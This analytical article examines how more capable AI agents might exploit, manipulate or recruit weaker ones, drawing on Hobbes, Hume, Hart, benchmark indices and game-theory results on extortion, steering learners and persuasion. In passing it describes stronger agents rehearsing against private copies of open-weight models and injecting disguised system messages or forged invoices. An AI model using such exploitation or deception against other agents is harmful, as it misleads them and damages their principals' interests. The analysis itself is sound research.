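# Intelligence inequality among interacting agents: when more capable systems exploit weaker ones

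## The assumption that strangers are roughly matched

Intelligence inequality among agents is a difference in general problem-solving ability between parties that talk, trade or work together. The capability gap between two agents is the size of that difference, however one measures it. An agent is a person or an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an AI agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Intelligence inequality became a practical concern when firms and private users began sending AI systems to act for them in markets, inboxes and online forums, where other systems may be far stronger or far weaker.

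People do cheat each other, and some draw others into cults, yet hardly anyone thinks it reckless to chat with strangers in a public forum, partly because people assume a stranger is about as clever as they are. AI agents have no guarantee of being so closely matched. On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, a model small enough to run on a laptop may exchange messages with one that took hundreds of times as much computation to train. If the smaller model's developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the stronger agent could run a private copy and watch its inner workings while trying out different messages. On this argument, a wide enough gap lets stronger agents outwit weaker ones more or less at will.

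"Outwit" covers several wrongs. Exploitation means gaining at another's expense by using that party's limits in reasoning, memory or knowledge. A selling agent exploits a buyer if it detects that the buyer has lost track of an earlier, lower offer and then quotes the higher price again. It can do this without lying. Manipulation means changing what another believes or does by means that bypass or mislead its judgement. Inventing a rival bidder is manipulation even if the buyer ends up paying a fair price. Cult-like influence, unlike an ordinary scam, creates a lasting commitment to a leader or doctrine that members spread, defend against contrary evidence and make sacrifices for. For example, one agent might post a prophecy, and others might save it to their memory files, repost it, explain away its failure, and keep spending their principals' money on the cause.

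### Rough equality in Hobbes, Hume and Hart

The idea that social life depends on rough equality is old. Parties are roughly equal when none is so much stronger or cleverer than the others that it can dominate them alone. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement in 1651, in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. He accepted that some men are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argued that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. His *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, better known as *De Cive*, comes close to defining equals as those who can do equal things to each other, the greatest of which is killing. Equality in this sense rests on mutual threat and has little to do with talent.

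Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. He reasoned that prudence is only experience, and that people who apply themselves equally for the same time gain equal experience. He set aside science and the arts that rest on words, since few people have them. Neither the argument nor the exclusion carries over to AI models, because developers give them very unequal amounts of "experience", and the models differ most visibly in science and skill with words.

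Hobbes thought equal ability led people into conflict rather than keeping them safe. It gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so they compete, fear one another and strike first, until a common power keeps them all in awe. He pointed out that even where there are laws and armed officers, people lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their own servants. On this account, public conversation is calm mainly because an authority stands behind it. If he was right, a forum of perfectly matched AI agents with nobody in charge would also be unsafe, and the argument from intelligence inequality relies too much on matching.

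Much later in *Leviathan*, in the chapter *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers what would follow if people were not equal. He argues that if a man had irresistible power, there would be no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. He uses this to explain God's right to govern, but the argument rests on power alone, so it applies to anyone with enough of it.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures who lived among people but were so weak, "both of body and mind", that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would place no limits on how people used their power, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted. Hume thought that rules of justice arise only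 because they are useful, and that rules restraining the strong have no use where the weak can never inconvenience them.

Hume's own examples suggest that the duty to treat weaker creatures gently does little to restrain the stronger party. He compared the imagined creatures to animals, and then to the peoples whom Europeans had colonised. The colonists' superiority, he wrote, tempted them to think they stood above these peoples as humans stand above animals, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His third example was the subjection of women in many nations, though he thought women commonly broke up the men's alliance by charm and tact. This exception is relevant here because the physically weaker party gained ground through social skill.

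The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Unlike Hobbes, he held that people differ even more in intellect than in strength. But no individual can subdue the rest for long without help, if only because "even the strongest must sleep at times". Hart called this approximate equality. He argued that it gives everyone a reason to accept a system of mutual restraint, and that it makes punishment workable because the people who support the law can normally overpower those who break it.

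Hart thought that without this rough equality, sanctions would fail or be as dangerous as the wrongs they were meant to suppress. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection", while rival strongmen kept an uneasy peace. He saw a real example in states, which differ vastly in strength and whose vital interests international law left alone for centuries. Hart also saw that equality between individuals offers limited protection, since slave-owning societies show that an organised group can hold down another even if none of its members is much stronger than other people. Software agents complicate his account further because they do not sleep, and one operator can run a thousand copies of the same agent, which makes it hard to say what dominating others "alone" would mean.

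All three writers had force in mind, or at least the possibility of it. Agents that only exchange text cannot kill one another, so a more capable agent has to work by influencing the weaker one's choices. The weaker agent can also stop replying, an option Hume's creatures lacked, but this protects it only if it can tell when to stop, and a large capability gap may well impair that judgement.

### Why the strong might prefer to trade

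Economists usually answer the gloomier predictions with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can write ten programs or translate twenty pages, while a weak agent can write one program or translate ten pages. The strong agent is better at both jobs. But to write one program, it gives up only two pages of translation, while the weak agent gives up ten. If the weak agent trades translated pages for programs, any rate between two and ten pages per program leaves both better off than working separately. The eight-page difference is the surplus, the total gain from trading one program, which the two agents divide between them.

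Comparative advantage implies that both parties benefit but doesn't determine how they share the benefit, as Econlib notes in a discussion of AI and work. At nine and a half pages a program, the strong agent takes seven and a half of the eight pages gained, and the weak agent still gains half a page. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on how they arrived at that rate. The strong agent may simply have a better bargaining position because it has many other customers. But it is exploitation if the strong agent got that rate because the weak agent couldn't work out that two pages would have been enough to compensate it.

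The theory also compares trading only with being left alone. An agent that can take what it wants, or persuade the other party to give it up, has a third option, and the arithmetic doesn't show that trade is better for that agent.

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, responded to a popular version of this objection, which holds that people do not trade with ants, so a vastly superior AI would have no reason to trade with people. She argued that ants could do many useful jobs for us. A million ants eat perhaps two kilograms of food a day, and for about $5 in sugar they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, where human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. They could also clean the insides of pipes or watch buildings for smoke. Nobody can take these services by force, since killing ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs. Grace argued that trade fails because people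 cannot tell ants what they want, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply. She conceded that people might one day be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them.

Grace's case for trade looks even stronger for two AI agents that both handle English. But the shared language that lets them make a deal also lets one lie to the other. People can put out poisoned bait for ants, but they can't talk ants into a bad contract. Grace says force is a poor way to get skilled work, but deception may be a fairly good one, because a weaker agent that has been deceived will do the work willingly.

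### How wide the gaps are

Chess seems to contradict the claim that people are roughly matched. Under the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The International Chess Federation publishes ratings from 1400 upwards, and the highest anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. By this formula, a player rated 1400 would score on average about one point in five thousand games against a player rated 2882, but would still beat most people who merely know the rules.

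So one person can far outclass another at a trained skill, but the skill is narrow. Carlsen's strength at chess presumably gives him no comparable advantage when he buys a car, and nobody has to play him for money. The assumption that strangers are roughly matched is defensible only as a claim about people's overall ability to deal with one another, which chess ratings do not measure. Whether even that claim holds depends on the evidence about fraud and recruitment.

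For AI models the nearest thing to a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some of its scores, with estimates of training compute in floating-point operations where Epoch AI gives one:

| Model | Release | Index score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | no estimate |
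| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | no estimate |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 142.9 | no estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 115.1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

These figures run to June 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the top of the range is higher in late 2026. They also still release small models. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported the release of Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines that scores unusually well for the number of parameters it uses at a time.

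The leading models are fairly close in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months. Two agents whose principals pay for leading models will therefore be roughly equal. Large gaps appear when one principal runs an old, small or cheap model, so intelligence inequality depends partly on what people are willing to spend.

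It is harder to say what a gap of 46 points amounts to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated C, D and α from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores don't determine a zero point or a unit, because the fit is equally good if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if they are all multiplied by a constant and every α is divided by it. The researchers therefore had to define the scale relative to one benchmark, WinoGrande, so it makes no sense to say that a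 model with 161 points is 40% more capable than one with 115.

Ho and colleagues make capability gaps more tangible by converting them into task length, the time people need for tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. On their original scale, one extra unit of capability corresponds to tasks about 40 times as long. GPT-5 is 1.25 units above Claude 2, which gives a factor of about 100. Those two models are about 31 points apart on the published index. If the same relation held over 46 points, the factor would be about 1,000. That extrapolation is rough and goes well beyond the models behind the original fit, but it suggests why the chess comparison does not reassure people who worry about agents meeting in forums, since the lead covers a broad range of tasks at once.

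### Why the scores do not measure power

The index formula has the same S-shape as the Elo formula, but the similarity is misleading. Elo compares two players to predict how they will do against each other, whereas the index formula compares a model with a test and includes no second model. A model might gain thirty points by getting better at mathematics and code without getting any better at spotting or making false claims.

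Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture capability. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. The overall score could be even less accurate at predicting performance on tasks very unlike these benchmarks, such as haggling or resisting a swindler.

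Training compute is a worse measure of capability. GPT-4.5 took about 65 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but scores eleven points lower on the index. Later developers get more out of each operation, so comparing training compute across several years mostly measures differences in efficiency. Model size is also misleading. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scores 131.0, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 129.0 with nearly thirty times as many parameters.

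Much of what lets one agent exploit another is unrelated to ability. A seller who knows that a car's gearbox is failing can cheat a more capable buyer who does not. A weak agent with authority to approve payments can hold up a stronger agent that lacks it. A private copy of an opponent to rehearse against is also an advantage in information. Access to one depends on whether the opponent's weights have been published, so a patient attacker of modest ability could rehearse against a large open-weight model just as well. If an experiment gives the stronger model secret knowledge as well as greater ability, it cannot show which advantage produced the result.

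Agents also differ in disposition, meaning what they tend to do with their abilities. A doctor could mislead most patients but usually does not. Hume's helpless creatures had only human kindness to rely on, so their safety depended entirely on the disposition of the strong. An AI agent's disposition comes from the developer's training and the principal's instructions, and an instruction to get the best price by any means may undo much of that training. A capable agent that deals honestly could be safer to meet than a mediocre one without scruples. Ability and disposition are hard to separate in practice, because models of different ability have usually been trained differently and so differ in disposition too. When the stronger of two models takes more from the weaker, the result alone does not show whether it did so because it was more capable or because it was greedier.

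## What game theory says about a stronger player facing a weaker one

Game theory leaves out differences in disposition by assuming that every player takes as much as it can get. Its models can therefore show how much a player without scruples gains from greater ability alone. That gain varies greatly between kinds of game, and in some games greater ability gives no advantage.

### A floor under the weaker player

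In odds and evens, two players each show a 0 or a 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, Even wins a point from Odd, and if they differ, Odd wins a point from Even. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Odd is much the weaker thinker and chooses its number by tossing a fair coin each round. Whether Even shows 0 or 1, the numbers match half the time, so its average gain is zero however cleverly it chooses. Knowing that Odd is tossing a coin, or having a copy of Odd's program, doesn't help Even unless it can also predict the coin.

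John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game for two players has a floor of this kind. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the stronger and the weaker player choose their moves, and let u(x, y) be the stronger player's average gain. Then

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

Both sides equal the value of the game. The right-hand side implies that the weaker player has a minimax strategy that holds any opponent to that value, however intelligent the opponent is. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) explain in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that, against this strategy, the opponent can expect at most T times the value over T rounds.

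The payoff that a minimax strategy guarantees can be low, though. In a casino game that favours the house, the best strategy only limits the expected loss. The weaker player also has to know its minimax strategy. This strategy is obvious in odds and evens, but nobody knows it for chess, which is why a grandmaster can beat a novice so reliably. Minimax play can also miss gains from an opponent's mistakes. In odds and evens, a player who chooses by tossing a coin wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who shows 0 every time.

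### Players with limited memory

A player that follows a fixed routine without randomizing can lose almost every round. Game theorists model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's move. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states it needs, as is usual in this field. A machine that plays 0, 1, 1 repeatedly needs three states. Once an opponent works out the pattern, it wins every round.

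The game theorist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the stronger player gains almost nothing from extra states unless it has exponentially more than the weaker player. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) states the result precisely. One player chooses among automata with n states and the other among automata with f(n) states, where f(n) is at least n but grows more slowly than any exponential (formally, f(n) = 2^o(n)). As n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round, which is zero in odds and evens. For large enough n, even a player with n¹⁰ states has almost no advantage over a player with n.

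The weaker player is protected here because it may choose its automaton at random. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n moves. Before play starts, the weaker player can secretly draw one at random and use a machine that repeats it forever. An opponent with too few states cannot store a separate winning reply to each sequence, so this single draw can replace a coin toss in every round. Hernández and Solan compare this to firms that train their staff differently. A salesperson who doesn't know how a firm trained its buyer in effect faces a random opponent, even if the buyer follows a fixed script. So the agent need not be able to randomise, as long as its principal can.

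An exponential advantage changes the result. Makarov proved that in odds and evens, a single automaton whose number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n can beat every n-state automaton in all but a finite number of rounds. Ben-Porath had already found a larger machine that does this by working through all n^(2n+1) · 2ⁿ possible opponents. It plays the perfect reply to one of them and moves on to the next whenever it loses a round. Eventually it reaches its true opponent and never loses again. Makarov's automaton can be smaller because it only has to predict the moves its opponent makes while the opponent keeps losing. Those moves always form an initial sequence followed by a repeating loop, and there are at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ · n such patterns.

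Nobody can do much better than Makarov's machine. There are about 2ⁿ/n essentially different loops of length n, and the winner needs at least n states to follow each one, which makes about 2ⁿ in all. The figures for two sizes of opponent, with Makarov's upper bound worked out from the constants in the proof, are:

| States needed | Against 10 states | Against 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| To beat every automaton of that size: lower bound | 990 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
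| To beat every one: Makarov's construction | 9 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| To beat every one: Ben-Porath's method | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³⁴ |
| To beat one known automaton, starting state unknown | 100 | 10,000 |

These states are the different contents a machine's memory can have, not model parameters, which fix the rule for moving from one state to the next. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible contents, so 100 states need only 7 bits, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ states need only 134. The gap looks easy to achieve at this scale, but it soon becomes impossible as the weaker player's memory grows. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory, or about 125 characters of text, can have about 10³⁰¹ states. An automaton that beat every machine of that size would need about 10³⁰¹ bits of memory, which no physical system could hold.

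This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem concerns a player that must be ready for every possible opponent. A player that knows its opponent's program but not its starting state (the last row of the table) needs at most n² states, which take only twice as many bits of memory as the opponent's n states. A stronger agent with a private copy of a weaker one is in roughly that position, unless the weaker agent truly randomises. Even without a copy, a stronger agent that guesses well could start with the likely strategies, because a real opponent probably uses only a tiny fraction of those its memory would allow.

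### Steering a player that learns

Many players, such as bidding programs in online auctions, do more of what has worked. A learner's regret after T rounds is the total it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

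In zero-sum games, learning from past rounds is nearly as safe as playing the minimax strategy. Assos and colleagues bound how much an opponent can gain against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, a popular algorithm that moves probability towards actions with high past payoffs at a speed set by a step size η. If the learner has m actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their bounds imply that the opponent's total payoff over T rounds exceeds T times the game's value by at most ln(m)/η + ηT/2. With two actions, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, that limit is about 39 points.

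A learner can lose far more in games that are not zero-sum, as trade and bargaining usually are not. The benchmark for these games is the Stackelberg value V. This is the most the stronger player, called the optimizer, can earn per round if it publicly commits to a set of probabilities for its moves and the learner then makes its best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can get within any chosen margin of V per round in the long run against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no redundant actions. In some games the optimizer can get much more than V.

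In the paper's example game, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. This version uses 0.01 in place of a small quantity that depends on the learning algorithm.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer benefits from playing Bottom when the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

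Suppose they now play 1,000 rounds, and the learner is mean-based, meaning that it nearly always plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Over those rounds, Left would have earned the learner 5 in total, Right 0 and Mid −500, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the other 500. Left's total falls below Right's within about five rounds. Mid is now the best reply by far, but its total starts so low that it only gets back to 0 at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right, and the optimizer earns 2 points a round, or about 1,000 in all, compared with 0 from commitment.

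The learner finishes with about 0, though switching to Mid at halfway would have earned it about 500. By its own measure of success it still did well, because its regret is close to zero: no single action played for all 1,000 rounds would have done better. The optimizer exploited the learner without lying, by using the learner's limited way of remembering the past to make a profit.

Mark Braverman and colleagues showed earlier, as Assos and colleagues recount, that in some repeated auctions a seller who knows that the buyer bids using a common learning algorithm can take almost all of the surplus.

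Deng and colleagues found that the optimizer cannot earn more than V per round in the long run if the game is constant-sum, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has no swap regret. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same number, so anything extra for the optimizer is regret for the learner. A learner has swap regret if, in the rounds in which it played a given action, some other action would have done better. In the example, Mid would have earned a point in each of the 495 or so rounds in which the learner played Right. With only two actions, a learner that has no regret also has no swap regret.

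Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The change takes little more than better bookkeeping, so a weaker agent can protect itself from this kind of steering without becoming as clever as its opponent. It still gets only its payoff from the Stackelberg outcome, which may be small.

Steering well is also computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that near-optimal steering of mean-based learners is NP-hard in general-sum games, where payoffs need not add up to a constant. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff, even if it knows the learner's exact rule and can randomise its moves. Their proof turns a network into a game. The optimizer activates a point on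 the network and then collects a reward from it, but activating two connected points spoils the reward. A good plan would therefore reveal a large set of points with no connections between them, and finding such sets is a well-known hard problem.

In zero-sum games the optimizer's task is easy because it only has to make the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total will then fall short of the best possible by no more than the learner's regret bound. However, the optimizer has little to gain from steering the learner in these games, and steering can be intractable in games where there is a lot to gain.

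That gives the learner little protection in practice. The hard games are worst cases that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis built for the proof, and the number of actions in them grows with the length of the game. The proof also shows only that near-optimal plans are hard to compute. An optimizer that finds half of the available profit has still exploited the learner, and playing Top and then Bottom takes no computing.

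These results cover one optimizer and one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, showed that an optimizer facing two learners is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. In a small counterexample, the learners settle into a pattern that suits them both and gives the optimizer 0 per round, although the most favourable Stackelberg outcome would give it 1. A stronger agent facing several weaker ones therefore can't assume that a strategy that works against each one alone will work against them together.

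### Extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. For decades the repeated version was the standard model of how cooperation can arise among selfish players. Press and Dyson (2012) found that one player can force an unfair division of the payoffs on the other in this version (*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*).

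Their strategies need a memory of just one round. The extortioner, X, sets four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson wrote the long-run scores of both players as ratios of determinants in which X alone controls one column. With a suitable choice of that column the numerator vanishes, and this forces a linear relation between the scores, whatever the other player, Y, does. X can choose the relation

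(X's score − 1) = χ × (Y's score − 1),

where χ is the extortion factor. Both players measure their gains from 1, the score for mutual defection, and X always gains χ times as much as Y.

For a factor of 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after X alone cooperated, 7/26 after Y alone cooperated, and never after both defected. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 in the long run and defects in the other 4. X then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, while Y averages 7 × 3/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Each would get 3 under mutual cooperation. Y could retaliate by always defecting, but would then get only 1. Whenever Y's score improves, X's improves three times as much, so a player that cares only about its own score ends up cooperating fully.

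Press and Dyson simulated a player facing an opponent, X, that used an extortion factor of 5. The player changed its strategy in small steps, always in a direction that raised its own score. In all ten runs they show, it ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while X scored 3.94.

A longer memory doesn't help Y. Against an opponent that remembers one round, any strategy based on the last thousand rounds gives the same results as some strategy based on one. Y might do better by understanding that X can change its strategy, which Press and Dyson call having a theory of mind. Y can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that X will settle for less. The repeated dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Experiments are needed to show whether people do refuse. *Outlearning extortioners*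 (2023) studies such resistance in theory and describes "unbending" strategies that can foster fairness. But resistance achieves nothing if X will not change its strategy.

Extortioners do badly against each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) point out that two extortioners end in permanent mutual defection and score 1 each. Other strategies can therefore easily invade a population of extortioners. Adami and Hintze also dispute the claim that players with short memories set the rules, since it takes memory to recognise an opponent from its moves. The two positions are compatible because a short memory is enough against one fixed opponent, while a player that meets many kinds has to work out which one it is facing.

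Recognition can also help the exploiters. Adami and Hintze studied a related strategy that holds its opponent's score at 2, and gave its users a tag so that they could recognise and cooperate with one another. Against players who always defect, the tagged group takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If its rivals can also recognise their own kind, the threshold rises to about 69%. On forums where many agents run on the same model, shared habits of speech could serve as a tag.

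### The tyranny of the weak

An extortioner wins because it keeps its strategy fixed while its opponent adapts. Its power doesn't come from intelligence, since the strategy consists of four numbers that any simple program can follow.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, concluded that limited reasoning can be an advantage. They studied repeated games between a player with unlimited reasoning and one restricted to connected finite automata, which can get from any state back to any other. The unlimited player can safely experiment with such an automaton, because no mistake is permanent. It therefore has a dominant strategy, which is to learn how the automaton works and then make the best reply. This strategy is best whatever automaton it meets, but it makes the unlimited player predictable. The weaker player can choose an automaton to which the best reply is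 generous, a form of "blackmail" that Gilboa and Samet called the tyranny of the weak.

For example, a machine with five states can play the prisoner's dilemma by alternating between cooperating and defecting as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row, and then starts again. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3 and 0 points in turn, an average of 1.5 per round. One that always defects averages 1. One that defects whenever the machine cooperates, and then cooperates through the punishment, gets 5 points followed by three zeros, an average of 1.25. No other pattern does better than constant cooperation, so even a perfect reasoner cooperates every time. The machine then averages 4, more than the extortioner in Press and Dyson's example.

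This works only when the players can gain from cooperation. Gilboa and Samet showed that in zero-sum games, the unlimited player can push any finite automaton down to its security level, the highest payoff it could have guaranteed itself. The weak player's threats don't work in these games because anything that hurts it helps its opponent.

Players must also be able to carry out their threats. Hernández and Solan studied players who lose some payoff for every state in the machines that play for them, and who would therefore drop the ability to punish if they never needed it. In their equilibria, both sides start by punishing each other to prove that they can. They then make a long stretch of meaningless moves, which hides how their machines work, before beginning regular play. Hernández and Solan showed that these equilibria can support almost any division that gives each player more than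 the other could hold it down to, including fair divisions.

A weak AI agent could benefit in the same way from a firm instruction, such as a price limit it has no authority to exceed. A stronger agent that understood this would have to work within the limit. But the limit is only a commitment if the weak agent can't be talked out of it, and a language model might be. An automaton in these games never faces that danger, because its opponent has no way to argue with it. A strong agent can also commit first, and it may be better at making its commitment believable.

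### Persuading a rational listener

Economists have a separate theory of what one player can achieve by controlling what another learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly.

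If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can double this by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

Rationality limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it. Here she is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and puts the probability of guilt at 50% in the other 60%, which averages to her initial 30% (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The strategy works because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at 50%. The prosecutor raises her belief to exactly that level because raising it further would reduce the number of convictions.

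The judge is no worse off than before. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation she is right about 30 of the 60 she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which again makes 70. In general, messages can't make a rational receiver worse off on average if she knows how the sender produces them, because she could always ignore them and do what she would have done anyway. This holds even if the sender is cleverer than she is. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation, which could have made her right every time, and 30 innocent people go to prison. Similarly, messages that leave an AI agent no worse off could harm its principal if the agent's goals differ from the principal's.

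A credulous judge, who takes every incriminating result as proof of guilt, is far worse off. The prosecutor can run an investigation that incriminates everybody, and she will convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. A rational judge would learn nothing from such an investigation and would go on acquitting. The credulous judge's average belief in guilt rises from 30% to 100%, whereas a rational judge's would stay at 30%, as the rule about averages requires.

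The outcome depends on whether the receiver knows how the sender chose what to show her. A capability gap could matter most here, because a stronger agent can think of ways of selecting evidence that a weaker one has never considered. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication with a rational receiver would give the sender a higher payoff than their model allows, but that limit doesn't apply to a receiver who misunderstands the sender's method. She can still protect herself by ignoring the sender completely, though she then loses everything she might have learned from honest senders.

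### What the models leave out

Most of these results either assume that thinking takes no time or effort, or limit players' memory but not their time. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. In standard theory Bob always wins because the factors always exist, but in practice Alice would choose a number too hard for him to factor.

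Fortnow and Santhanam fix the theory by shrinking each player's payoff by a small fraction for every step of computation. If both players' payoffs halve every second, but one computer performs a million operations per second and the other a trillion, the player with the faster machine loses only about a millionth as much per operation. In their model, Alice can win exactly when factoring is hard for typical numbers of the kind she can generate quickly. The model comes closer to a real capability gap than counting states does, but it still treats the gap as a difference in speed, so a slow player could always catch up given enough time.

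The models also assume that both players know every possible move, which a weak agent in a real conversation does not. A stronger agent might send it a forged invoice, or an instruction disguised as a system message, and a minimax strategy computed without these moves gives no protection against them. For agents that deal in language, this may be a more serious gap in the theory than the omission of computing time, because it undermines the weak agent's guaranteed minimum payoff even in simple zero-sum dealings.

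Finally, the players' goals never change in these models. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out any effect of the sender on the receiver's payoffs, and in the other models the payoffs are part of the rules. This framework can at least roughly describe manipulation through false beliefs, but not cult-like influence, which changes what the follower wants. A floor on the follower's payoff does not protect the follower if the leader can persuade it to value something else.

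## What ability gaps between people do

People are less ruthless and less consistent than the players in game theory, so only experiments can show what a more intelligent person gains at the expense of a less intelligent one. Economists have run such experiments by giving students an intelligence test and then having them play games against one another for money.

### Clever and less clever players

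People who score higher on cognitive tests take money from lower scorers when one player's gain has to be another's loss. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns, and split each session into a top and a bottom half by score. The students then played a guessing game ten times in fixed groups of three. Each picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and $6 went to whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 35 or a little less. But if all three reason this way, the target drops to about 25, and repeating the argument leads to 0, which is the only equilibrium.

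In mixed groups, the higher scorers earned only 11 cents more than the lower scorers in the first round, which could easily be chance. Over all ten rounds they earned $3.56 more. The average player won $20, so the higher scorers won roughly $21.80 and the lower scorers $18.20, a difference of about a fifth. The higher scorers seem to have predicted their opponents' guesses better rather than simply guessed lower, since the average guesses of the two halves were almost the same. In the model that Gill and Prowse fitted to the data, a level-0 player copies the group's last average, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Higher scorers reasoned at higher levels when their opponents were also high scorers, whereas lower scorers didn't adjust to their opponents.

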